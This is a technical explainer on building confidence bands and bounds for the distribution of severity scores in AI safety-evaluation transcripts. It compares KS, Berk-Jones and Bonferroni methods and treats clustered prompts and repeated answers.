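For a one-sided band, replace the 2 inside the logarithm with 1. Massey worked through an example in which a researcher wants to be 99% sure of estimating a whole curve to within 2 percentage points, and arrived at 6,643 draws. The DKW formula gives 6,623, and the difference comes from Massey's rounding of a constant to 1.63. At 95% confidence:

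| Margin | Draws, two-sided | Draws, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | 600 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 3,745 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 14,979 |
| 0.1 points | about 1.84 million | about 1.50 million |

Because ε is squared, halving the width of the band requires four times as many transcripts. The margins in the upper rows are fine for describing typical behaviour, but a developer who wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations go badly wrong would need the margin in the bottom row. The 1.5 million transcripts it requires would suffice only if none of them went badly wrong.

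### The band around model A

The next table sets the one-sided KS band for model A beside the exact binomial bounds from earlier.

| Threshold | Observed tail share | Exact bound, one threshold | KS band, all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 30.0% | 32.5% | 33.9% |
| 5 or more | 4.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% |
| 7 or more | 1.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| 8 or more | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| 9 or more | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
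| 10 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.9% |

At a threshold of 2, the KS limit is only slightly larger than the exact bound. At 8 it is almost four times as large, and at 10 it is 13 times as large. The band also hardly separates model A from model B. At 8, the limit is 4.5% for model A, which reached that score six times, and 3.9% for model B, which never scored above 3.

Covering every threshold at once accounts for very little of the extra width. Bonferroni's correction also covers all nine thresholds, and its limit at 8 was about 1.5%.

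The band is too wide in the tails because its margin is constant. The standard deviation of F̂(x) over repeated samples is √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n), which is largest where F is 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. With 1,000 transcripts, it is 1.6 points at the median and 0.24 points at model A's threshold of 8, where F is 99.4%. The 3.9-point margin is therefore about 2.4 standard deviations at the median, which is reasonable for a band, and about 16 at the threshold. If the true share of transcripts beyond the threshold were 4.5%, fewer than one sample in a trillion would contain six or fewer of them, so a 95% band does not need to include that value.

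Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives exp(−2nε²) for the tail share at one threshold fixed in advance. The one-sided DKW inequality gives exactly the same bound for all thresholds together, so anyone already using Hoeffding's inequality can cover the whole curve without a wider margin. But both bounds have to hold for a share of 50%, and they are loose for shares near 0 or 1 because they make no allowance for the much smaller variance there.

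The KS limit gets looser relative to the exact bound as the sample grows. With no hits at a threshold, the exact bound is roughly 3/n and the KS limit is 1.22/√n. Going from 1,000 transcripts to 10,000 cuts the exact bound from 0.3% to 0.03%, but the KS limit only falls from 3.9% to 1.2%. OpenAI's simulated deployment of GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, one of the largest samples in any recent system card. The exact upper bound was 0.084%, but the KS limit for the same data is 0.59%, seven times as high.

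Dümbgen and Wellner (2023), in *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, treat it as well known that KS bands give "little or no information in the tails". *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) contrasts the fixed-width DKW band with variable-width bands, which can be much narrower at both ends. The next section covers variable-width bands.

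The KS band is still a sensible choice for claims about the bulk of the scores. For example, it shows that at least 81.1% of model A's transcripts would score 2 or less, compared with 83.0% from the exact method. Its formula also fits on one line and needs no simulation.

### Reading quantiles off the band

The band also bounds the quantiles of F, because the q-quantile is at most x exactly when F(x) is at least q. An upper bound on the q-quantile is the lowest score at which the lower edge of the band, F̂(x) − ε, reaches q.

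Take model A's 95th percentile. In the sample it is 4, because 96% of transcripts scored 4 or less. The lower edge of the one-sided band is 94.9% at a score of 6 and 95.5% at 7, so the upper bound on the 95th percentile is 7. The same steps give:

| Percentile | In the sample | Upper bound from the KS band |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 | 1 |
| 90th | 3 | 4 |
| 95th | 4 | 7 |
| 99th | 7 | 10 |

The bound on the 99th percentile is vacuous because no transcript can score above 10. At a score of 9, where the ECDF has already reached 100%, the lower edge of the band is only 96.1%. The band therefore gives no bound below 10 for any percentile above the 96.1th, and this would still be true if all 1,000 transcripts had been harmless. An informative bound on the 99th percentile requires ε to be no more than 0.01, which takes 14,979 transcripts. The 99.9th percentile takes about 1.5 million.

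The exact binomial bounds are tighter with the same 1,000 transcripts. They show that at most 0.6% of the population scores 9 or more, so the 99th percentile is at most 8. This upper limit stays at 8 even with Bonferroni's correction for all nine thresholds.

The band also gives loose upper limits on averages. The average score among the worst 1% of model A's sample (its CVaR) is 7.8, but the band's upper limit is 10, because the band allows for 3.9% of conversations in the population to score 10. For the worst 5%, the sample average is 5.6 and the limit is 9.5. For the ordinary mean, the worst case within the band moves 3.9% of the population from a score of 1 to a score of 10, which raises the mean from 1.61 to 1.96. The upper end of the usual interval for the mean was 1.69.

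### What the guarantee assumes

The DKW inequality holds for a distribution of any shape, but it requires independent draws. Repeated answers to one prompt, or prompts written in families, make the margin too narrow, as the section on clustered prompts explains.

The draws must also come from one fixed population. If the developer updates the model halfway through, or changes how the investigator writes scenarios, the sample becomes a mixture that may not match any system the developer will release. The sample size must be fixed in advance, because the band no longer has 95% coverage if the developer keeps adding transcripts until the curve looks good.

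Massart's proof does not apply to a fixed benchmark, where the 1,000 prompts are the entire population of interest and the only randomness is in the model's answers. Some prompts are then much more likely than others to produce a high score, so the draws are independent but not identically distributed. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, studies this case for problems that a model either solves or fails. Ye lists the usual DKW margin as unproven in that setting, but proves that a margin of 4/√n + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ) is valid, which for 1,000 problems is 16.5 points. The usual margin is probably still wide enough in practice, because the scores vary less when the prompts stay the same than when they are drawn afresh.

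If the benchmark represents a wider population of problems, Ye adds a DKW margin to account for the choice of problems. In simulations with 1,000 problems and 128 answers to each, this raised the median interval width from 0.060 for the benchmark itself to 0.156 for the population. The wider interval holds for every threshold at once.

Finally, F is the distribution of the judge's scores. If the judge gives a 3 to transcripts that deserve an 8, a larger sample produces a narrower band around the wrong curve. A later section deals with judges that are wrong or inconsistent.

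## Bands that are narrower in the tails

The KS band has the same margin at every score. To make it narrower in the tails, we can divide each gap |F̂(x) − F(x)| by the standard deviation of F̂(x), √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n), before taking the largest. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023), which surveys the available bands, credits Anderson and Darling with introducing a statistic of this kind in 1952.

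This repair fails because when a rare event appears in a sample, its observed share is many standard deviations above its expected share. Suppose one transcript in a million would score 10. A sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing such a transcript, and if it does, the observed share is about 32 standard deviations above the true one. In a normal distribution, an event with a 0.1% chance is only about three standard deviations out. The band must be wide enough to cover these outliers, and because it uses the same multiple of the standard deviation everywhere, it becomes too wide everywhere.

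A band that allows the same number of standard deviations at every threshold is too wide. With 1,000 draws, critical values published by Dümbgen and Wellner put that number at about 6.5 for a two-sided 95% band. At the median, the band extends 10 percentage points either side, compared with 4.3 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) band. If no draw reaches a threshold, the upper limit on the tail share is 4.0%, only slightly better than the KS band's 4.3%.

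### The Berk-Jones band

In 1979, Berk and Jones proposed a different measure of the gap between an observed share a and a candidate b for the true share:

K(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. It is zero when a and b are equal and grows as they separate. nK is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the observed count if the true share were a with its probability if the true share were b. K therefore comes from the binomial distribution and needs no normal approximation.

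For 1,000 transcripts, the KS band's one-sided margin is 3.9 points. At that distance, n·K is about 3 when the observed share is 50% and the candidate is 53.9%, but about 28 when the observed share is 0.6% and the candidate is 4.5%. The second candidate therefore fits the data far worse, even though the gap in percentage points is the same.

The band takes three steps:

1. For a candidate curve F, compute n·K(F̂(x), F(x)) at every score x and take the largest value.
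2. Find out how large that maximum gets by chance. Draw n uniform random numbers, compare their ECDF with the true uniform CDF in the same way, and repeat this thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the results is the critical value.
3. At each score, keep every value of F(x) for which n·K is no greater than the critical value. The lowest and highest of these are the limits of the band.

Uniform numbers are enough in step 2 for the same reason as with the KS band. Dümbgen and Wellner calculated the critical values with an exact recursion instead of simulation and got 5.377 for 100 draws and 5.804 for 1,000. Step 3 comes from Owen, who turned the Berk-Jones test into a confidence band in 1995.

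Most of the limits require a numerical search, but the limit for zero hits has a formula. Since K(0, p) is −ln(1 − p), the largest tail share the band allows is 1 − e^(−5.804/1000), or 0.58%. The two-sided KS limit is more than seven times as high.

The band is still valid when scores are tied. Dümbgen and Wellner show that its coverage is at least 95% for discrete distributions too, although the band is then wider than necessary.

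Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, used both kinds of band to choose among AI model configurations. They compared the performance each band could guarantee when the user tolerated a given failure rate. The Berk-Jones band gave the stronger guarantee at most failure rates, especially low ones, but the DKW band was slightly better at intermediate rates.

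### The cost in the middle

The Berk-Jones band is wider than the KS band near the median, and this disadvantage grows slowly with sample size. A larger sample reaches further into the tails, which creates more chances for a large discrepancy, so the critical value rises from 5.377 at 100 draws to 6.001 at 4,000, roughly in line with ln(ln n). The same critical value applies at the median, so allowing for discrepancies in the tails makes the limits at the median wider too.

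Dümbgen and Wellner fix this by subtracting a correction from n·K before taking the maximum. For a share t, the correction is C(t) + νD(t), where:

- C(t) = ln( ln( e / (4t(1 − t)) ) )
- D(t) = ln(1 + C(t)²)
- ν is a constant above 3/4, which they set to 1 in their tables

The correction is zero at the median, about 2.6 at a share of 1% and 3.4 at 0.1%. When the observed and candidate shares have different corrections, the method uses the smallest correction in the range between the two shares. Large discrepancies in the tails no longer raise the critical value, which stays at about 4.6 for all sample sizes from 100 to 4,000.

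The next table gives the distance from the observed tail share to its upper limit, in percentage points, for two-sided 95% bands. The last two columns for each sample size come from solving the inequality in step 3 with the exact critical values.

| Observed tail share | KS, n = 100 | Berk-Jones, n = 100 | Dümbgen-Wellner, n = 100 | KS, n = 1,000 | Berk-Jones, n = 1,000 | Dümbgen-Wellner, n = 1,000 |
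|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.4 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 13.4 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 13.4 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0% | 13.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Both bands are already narrower than the KS band at a tail share of 10%. Dümbgen and Wellner prove that their band and Owen's become equally accurate in the tails as the sample grows, but at 1,000 draws their limit for zero hits is still a quarter higher than Owen's. Their band is the better choice for showing the whole distribution. For a claim that severe behaviour is rare, the plain Berk-Jones band is preferable, because more accuracy at the median doesn't justify a higher limit in the tail.

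The critical value for any band should match the actual sample size. Stepanova and Pavlenko proposed a related band in 2018 and used critical values that are correct only for infinitely large samples. Dümbgen and Wellner calculated that, with those values and 1,000 observations, the nominal 95% band has 93.7% coverage.

### The Learned-Miller and DeStefano band

Most of the KS band's permitted 5% error occurs near the median. Another design spreads the error evenly, so that the band is equally likely to fail at every point. *A Probabilistic Upper Bound on Differential Entropy* (DeStefano and Learned-Miller) develops this band for the CDF to bound entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) explains the band clearly and gives a faster way to compute it.

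When the n hidden uniform numbers behind the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the i-th follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n + 1 − i. The construction gives each sorted number an interval that contains it with probability 1 − α′, and sets α′ so that all n intervals contain their numbers in 95% of samples.

These intervals give limits on F. If i transcripts scored x or less, then F(x) lies between the i-th and (i+1)-th hidden numbers. The lower end of the i-th interval is therefore a lower limit for F(x), and the upper end of the (i+1)-th interval is an upper limit.

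Lourie and colleagues left open whether the band remains valid for discrete scores. It does if its limits at x depend only on how many observations lie at or below x, because Dümbgen and Wellner's result for discrete distributions covers any such band. Applying the i-th interval to F at the i-th lowest score would be wrong. Model A's lowest transcript scored 1, so the first interval would be applied to F(1), which is about 70%. That interval is meant for the lowest of 1,000 uniform numbers, which is almost always below 1%.

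Finding α′ is the difficult part. The original method tries a value, simulates thousands of bands to measure their joint coverage, adjusts the value and repeats. Lourie and colleagues need only one round of simulation. For each simulated sample, they record how wide the intervals would have to be to contain all n numbers, and take the 95th percentile of these widths. They also replace the original intervals, which leave equal probability in each tail, with the narrowest intervals that contain the same probability. In their experiments on tuning curves, the resulting band was tighter than the DKW and KS bands almost everywhere.

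With equal-tailed intervals and no hits, the upper limit on the tail share is 1 − (α′/2)^(1/n). The limit depends on α′ only through its logarithm, so it changes slowly. For 1,000 transcripts, any α′ between 0.05% and 0.5% gives a limit between 0.6% and 0.8%, close to the limits from the two bands in the table. This band is wider than the KS band in the middle because less of its permitted error is allocated to the median.

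With 6 hits in 1,000, the limit comes from the same beta distribution as the exact binomial bound for one threshold. The Learned-Miller and DeStefano band is therefore a collection of exact binomial bounds, one for each possible count, each at a confidence level above 95%.

### Nine bounds for a ten-point scale

All of these bands protect against errors at every height of the curve, because a continuous score could have a threshold anywhere. The problem is easier for whole-number scores from 1 to 10, because only the nine values F(1) to F(9) are unknown. Nine exact one-sided binomial bounds make a complete band if each has an error rate of 0.05/9, or 0.56%, which is Bonferroni's correction. This method needs no simulation, does not assume a continuous distribution, and holds at any sample size.

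For model A, this gives the following limits. The Berk-Jones column uses the critical value for a two-sided 90% band, 5.027, because such a band fails on each side in about 5% of samples.

| Threshold | Observed tail share | One threshold | Nine thresholds | Berk-Jones | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 30.0% | 32.5% | 33.8% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 5 or more | 4.0% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
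| 7 or more | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 8 or more | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| 9 or more | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

At a threshold of 8, covering the whole curve raises the limit by only about a third of a percentage point. The nine limits are lower than the KS limits in every row, even at a threshold of 2. The KS limit would be lower only for a tail share near 50%, and by less than 0.2 points.

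Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations go badly wrong takes about 1.5 million failure-free transcripts with the KS band, but only about 5,200 with exact bounds at nine thresholds. A single threshold fixed in advance would take about 3,000.

Limiting the band to fewer thresholds narrows it slightly. A developer who commits in advance to reporting only the thresholds from 7 to 10 can allow each bound an error rate of 1.25%, which lowers model A's limit at 8 from 1.5% to 1.4%. This gain is so small that it seems better to cover all nine thresholds and let readers choose among them.

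The Berk-Jones band has a greater advantage on finer scales. A scale from 1 to 100 has 99 thresholds, and dividing the 5% among them would raise the limit for 6 hits in 1,000 to 1.9% and the limit for zero hits to 0.76%. The Berk-Jones limits would still be 1.7% and 0.5%, because the band's critical value doesn't depend on the number of thresholds. They would also stay the same for continuous scores, such as an average over several judges' ratings.

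### The limit at 3/n

When an event never occurs in a sample of size n, no valid method can give a much tighter bound than these bands do. The exact 95% upper bound on the event's true share is then about 3/n, and no valid method can always report a smaller one. If a method did, a true share just above its bound would produce zero hits in more than 5% of samples, and the bound would be wrong in all of them.

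A band has access to all the scores, so one might hope that the lower scores could help. If the counts fall away steeply from 1 to 9, for instance, 10s ought to be very rare. Dümbgen and Wellner prove that this hope is mistaken unless one makes assumptions about the distribution. Their theorem concerns continuous distributions, but the argument also works for scores from 1 to 10:

- Start with a population in which no transcript scores 10, and suppose that a band reports a limit below ε on the share of 10s in a fraction π of samples.
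- Now replace a randomly chosen share ε of the population with transcripts that score 10.
- A sample from the new population misses all of these with probability (1 − ε)^n, and then looks exactly like a sample from the old one.
- The band is therefore wrong about the new population with probability of at least π(1 − ε)^n. If it has 95% coverage, this can't exceed 5%, so π is at most 0.05/(1 − ε)^n.

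With 1,000 transcripts, a valid 95% band can have a limit below 0.1% in at most 14% of samples, and below 0.2% in at most 37%. At 0.3% there is no such restriction, so the nine-threshold limit of 0.52% for model A's share of 10s is less than twice the lowest limit that a method could routinely give. To get a much lower limit, a developer needs more transcripts or an assumption that links the frequency of 10s to the scores that did occur.

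## Clustered prompts and repeated answers

The easiest way to collect more transcripts is to give the model the same prompts again. Five answers to each of 200 prompts produce 1,000 scores, as many as in the running example. But every band and bound so far relies on independent draws, and five answers to one prompt are not independent. If a prompt tests something the model does badly, several of its answers to that prompt will probably score badly.

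### What the scores describe

How much this matters depends on the target, and there are three candidates:

- a fixed benchmark, meaning how the model answers these 200 prompts
- a population of prompts like these, meaning how it would answer everything the same process could have produced
- deployment traffic, meaning how often real users will encounter the behaviour

Enough answers per prompt would remove nearly all the uncertainty about scores on a fixed benchmark. For a population of prompts, the choice of prompts adds uncertainty that repeated answers can't remove. Deployment traffic adds another source of uncertainty because test prompts differ from what users type, and the size of that difference can't be measured by adding more test prompts.

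The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark ("benchmark accuracy") from accuracy across the wider population of questions ("generalized accuracy"). It evaluates 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and compares three kinds of interval. The first uses the simple average, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. The second, called "regression-free", uses several trials per question and a formula suited to the type of accuracy being estimated. The third uses a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a regression that gives each question its own random difficulty.

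NIST's summary, *New Report*, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. All the methods estimated similar accuracies, but their intervals differed. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average's intervals were much too wide because they include variation from sampling questions, although the benchmark's questions are fixed. For generalised accuracy, they were valid but the widest of the three, and the GLMM's were the narrowest. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because one model can be better on these questions without enough evidence that it is better on others.

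The GLMM's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, usually including that question difficulties are normally distributed. That seems a reasonable tradeoff when estimating an average, but an estimate of the share of answers scoring 8 or higher would depend heavily on the assumed shape.

Researchers disagree about which target should be the default. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a fixed set appropriate only when the questions themselves matter, as in a driving test with published questions. Ye also defends a fixed set for comparing two models on the same problems and for auditing a fixed collection of items. Safety claims are almost always about a population of prompts, since a released model will receive prompts that were not in the test set.

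Handwritten prompts make the population hard to define. Computing a confidence band for their scores means treating the prompts as independent draws from everything the same authors might write. Authors try to cover every category and avoid repetition, so the set is more varied than a random draw and the band is probably too wide. But they also reuse templates and favourite themes, which makes the band too narrow. Developers can account for the templates by recording which prompts share one and treating each group as a single unit. Otherwise, a claim about only the fixed benchmark needs the fewest assumptions.

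Estimating the distribution of scores in deployment from test prompts requires knowing each topic's share of traffic and assuming that users' requests on that topic resemble the test prompts. For example, if 4% of answers to prompts about weapons score 5 or worse, and such requests make up 1 in 10,000 conversations, they would account for 4 bad answers per million conversations. Sampling past traffic, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding tasks, avoids the need to weight topics by their traffic shares, but it describes only the users sampled.

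### Two hundred prompts answered five times

The two-sided KS band has a margin of 0.043 with 1,000 independent transcripts and 0.096 with 200 prompts answered once each. If the target is a population of prompts, the valid margin is still 0.096 after adding four more answers per prompt, even though that makes 1,000 transcripts.

The simplest valid procedure is to keep the first answer to each prompt and ignore the rest. The developer must commit to using the first answer before seeing the scores, because otherwise it could pick the most favorable one. In large samples, the 0.096 margin is also valid around the average of all five answers, because averaging can only reduce variation. The band is then wider than necessary, by an amount that depends on how similar the answers to each prompt are.

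In the tail, repeats may not help at all. Suppose none of the 1,000 answers scores 10. If the scores were independent, the exact upper bound on the share of 10s would be 0.3%. But the model might give a 10 every time to a few prompts and never to the others. Five answers to a prompt would then be no more likely than one to include a 10, and the bound would be 1.5%, the same as for a single answer to each of the 200 prompts. A method that makes no assumption about how failures are spread across prompts has to allow for this case.

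For averages and tail shares, survey statisticians measure the cost of clustering with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, credits to Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(K − 1)

K is the number of answers per prompt, and the intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. If ρ is 0, the answers can be treated as independent, while if ρ is 1, every answer to a prompt gets the same score and answers after the first add no information. The effective sample size is the number of transcripts divided by the design effect.

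Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, estimated ρ by running most of their agents 64 times on each question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires finding facts in several documents. With five answers to each of 200 prompts, correlations of 0.30 and 0.77 would give effective sample sizes of about 450 and 245. These correlations are for whether an answer is correct. Severe scores have a separate ρ at each threshold, which could be high if a few prompts produce most of those scores.

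Related questions have the same effect as repeated answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions, with naive ones, using real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 maths problems into ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1 times as large, so the effect has to be measured for each test.

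Pooling all the answers can also make the interval too wide for a fixed benchmark. Ye cites a study of repeated runs on coding problems in which the pooled binomial interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide for new ones.

### More prompts or more answers

For one threshold, let p be a prompt's probability of producing a failure. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which collected eight responses to each of 200 prompts, gives the variance of a prompt's observed failure rate over K answers:

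Var(observed rate) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K

Dividing this by the number of prompts gives the variance of the overall failure rate. More answers per prompt shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. For a fixed number of transcripts, the variance is therefore smallest when each prompt has only one answer.

Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 questions with 4 trials each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 trials each. Their example implies a ρ of 0.83, higher than any they measured, but the reduction is still 65% at a ρ of 0.5. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the pooled formula for the standard error, which divides by the total number of trials and is invalid when trials are clustered.

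Collecting several answers per prompt makes sense when prompts are hard to write and answers are easy to generate. In an example from Miller, the success rates on the prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Collecting two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and the reduction can never exceed two-thirds, however many answers are collected.

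Miller advises against setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero to remove the answer noise. In the same example, if the model always gave its more likely answer, each question would have a success rate of either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions would triple. The total variance with one answer per question would be no lower than before, and repeating the questions could no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar shift in the source of the noise on CRUXEval, a coding test. For differences between pairs of models, most of the noise came from the questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from the sampled answers at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

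For safety tests, a more important objection to temperature zero is that it changes the behaviour being measured. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that such runs systematically understate tail risk because rare harmful answers appear only under repeated sampling. A band from temperature-zero answers covers the score distribution at that temperature, which is of little use if customers will use the model at 1.0.

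### Anthropic's audit and other clustered tests

The table compares the 200-prompt example with Anthropic's test of influence operations and its behavioural audit, in which two investigator models each run every scenario. The upper bounds are for a severe behaviour that never occurred, at one threshold fixed in advance.

| Design | Transcripts | Prompts or scenarios | KS margin, transcripts independent | KS margin, only prompts or scenarios independent | Upper bound, transcripts independent | Upper bound, only prompts or scenarios independent |
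|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 5 answers each | 1,000 | 200 | 0.043 | 0.096 | 0.30% | 1.5% |
| Behavioural audit | about 4,100 | about 2,100 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Influence operations | 160 | 16 | 0.107 | 0.34 | 1.9% | 17% |

The choice makes little difference for the audit. The best margin is between 0.021 and 0.030, and Anthropic could narrow that range by checking how strongly the two scores for each scenario agree. Shared themes could matter much more, since the margin could be as large as 0.078 if the 2,100 scenarios were variations on 300 ideas.

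An influence operations test with no failures in 160 conversations can't rule out a failure rate of 17% across similar scenarios if those conversations cover only 16 scenarios.

The investigators are another source of variation, since a third might have drawn out different behaviour. Two are too few to estimate that variation. Because Anthropic chose them deliberately, it seems better to treat them as fixed and limit the claim to what these two would find.

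### Bootstrapping the largest gap

Keeping one answer per prompt discards data, and the worst-case margin is too wide if the answers are only weakly correlated. The cluster bootstrap estimates a suitable margin from the data. For 200 prompts with five answers each:

1. Compute the ECDF, F̂, from all 1,000 scores.
2. Draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, and take all five answers each time a prompt comes up.
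3. Compute the ECDF of this new sample and record its largest gap from F̂ at any score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and find the 95th percentile of the recorded gaps.
5. Draw the band that far above and below F̂.

A one-sided band uses only how far the new curve rises above F̂. Each prompt's answers must stay together, because resampling them individually would wrongly treat them as independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluations, resamples whole clusters for its clustered confidence intervals. *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* (2024) builds bands for quantile curves, taking its critical value from the largest bootstrapped gap, as in step 4.

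The method extends to data clustered in more than one way, such as a test that runs every prompt with every system prompt. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2019), in *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays*, prove that suitable bootstraps of the whole curve converge in this setting. One version, the pigeonhole bootstrap, resamples the prompts and the system prompts separately, then uses the answers for each pair of a selected prompt and a selected system prompt.

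All of these guarantees hold only as the number of clusters grows, and researchers differ on how many are enough. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. In the simulations in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018), however, the pigeonhole bootstrap came close to its nominal coverage with only five clusters in each of two dimensions.

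Neither figure helps much with rare failures, because the tail of the curve depends on the few prompts that produced them. Suppose one prompt out of 200 gets a severe answer all five times, so the observed tail share is 0.5%. A bootstrap sample leaves that prompt out 37% of the time and rarely includes it more than three times, so the 95th percentile of the resampled tail shares is 1.5%. The exact binomial bound for one such prompt in 200 is 2.3%.

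If no prompt produced a severe answer, no bootstrap sample will contain one. The constant-width band from step 5 still leaves a margin there, but like the KS band, it is too wide in the tail. Dividing each gap by its standard error would narrow the band in the tail, but the standard error is zero when there are no severe answers. *Z-Estimation under Unignorably Large Clusters* (2026), which allows some clusters to be very large, justifies a band of this kind only if the standard deviations stay above zero across the whole curve.

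Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on small samples of clustered data. Neither the ordinary interval nor Miller's clustered version reached its nominal coverage, while a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster did. However, the simulation favoured the Bayesian model because the data came from the same distributions that the model used as its prior.

For severe scores, it is safer to count the prompts with at least one severe answer and compute an exact binomial bound from that count. This bounds the share of prompts that would produce a severe answer in five tries, which is at least as large as the share of answers that are severe. The bound holds for any sample size and any correlation between answers to the same prompt, and Bonferroni's correction extends it to all nine thresholds. It is loose when the severe answers are spread across many prompts. Six severe answers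 from six different prompts give a bound of 5.8%, compared with 1.2% if all 1,000 answers were independent.

### Failure rates for individual prompts

With repeated answers, we can also ask which prompts are dangerous and how often the model fails on each one. The curve of interest is then the distribution of failure rates across prompts, but the obvious estimate is misleading.

Suppose every prompt fails exactly 10% of the time. The chance of at least one failure in five answers is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Of 200 prompts, about 118 would appear never to fail and about 16 would appear to fail at least 40% of the time. The observed rates would have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, even though the true rates are identical.

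A KS band doesn't fix this, because it would cover the distribution of observed rates in five answers, which is the wrong curve. Adding prompts would only narrow the band around that curve. Ye found a similar problem with a common bootstrap that treats each observed rate as the true one. The bootstrap fell short of its nominal coverage in 41 of 135 simulated settings, even though the target was a fixed benchmark.

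Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one verdict (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) across the 20 answers. Across only the five answers at temperature 1.0, 13% to 24% did. The 20-answer range is higher partly because it mixes temperatures and partly because more answers give each prompt more chances to receive a different verdict. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one verdict, though some of those changes came from the judge.

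However, the prompts in that test differed in how consistent their verdicts were. A prompt was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers received the same verdict. For one model, 89% of the prompts that seemed to concern copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) drew 100 answers per prompt at each temperature. About 5.5% of answers failed at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1.0. Broadwater argues that benchmarks with one to three answers per prompt underestimate the risk. This is true of the share of prompts that ever fail, which can only rise as answers accumulate, but not of the average failure rate, which a single answer per prompt estimates without bias.

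#### Estimating the true spread

One remedy is to collect more answers per prompt. With 100 answers, the observed failure rate of a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with 13 points for five answers. Collecting 100 answers for every prompt is expensive. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that uses the results so far to choose which prompt to sample next, and it needs fewer samples than an even split. The method starts with a prior distribution for each prompt's failure rate and updates it after every answer. The choice of prior matters when there are few answers. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, a prompt with no failures in five answers still has a 53% chance of failing more than 10% of the time, which is far too pessimistic for a model that rarely fails.

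The other remedy is to estimate the distribution of true rates directly, by fitting a binomial mixture. For any candidate distribution, we can calculate the expected number of prompts with zero failures, one failure and so on. We then choose the candidate whose expected counts best match the observed counts.

An example from *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows how two tosses per coin can reveal the whole distribution of biases across many coins, even though they reveal little about any one coin. Suppose that two heads, two tails and each mixed order all turn up for about a quarter of the coins. The average probability of heads is then one half and the average of its square is one quarter, so the variance between coins is zero. All the coins must therefore be fair, including the half that landed the same way twice.

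In general, K answers per prompt determine only the first K moments of the distribution (mean, variance and so on), however many prompts there are. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) proves that the best-fitting mixture's error shrinks as 1/K when K is small relative to the number of prompts. The error from using the observed rates shrinks only as 1/√K.

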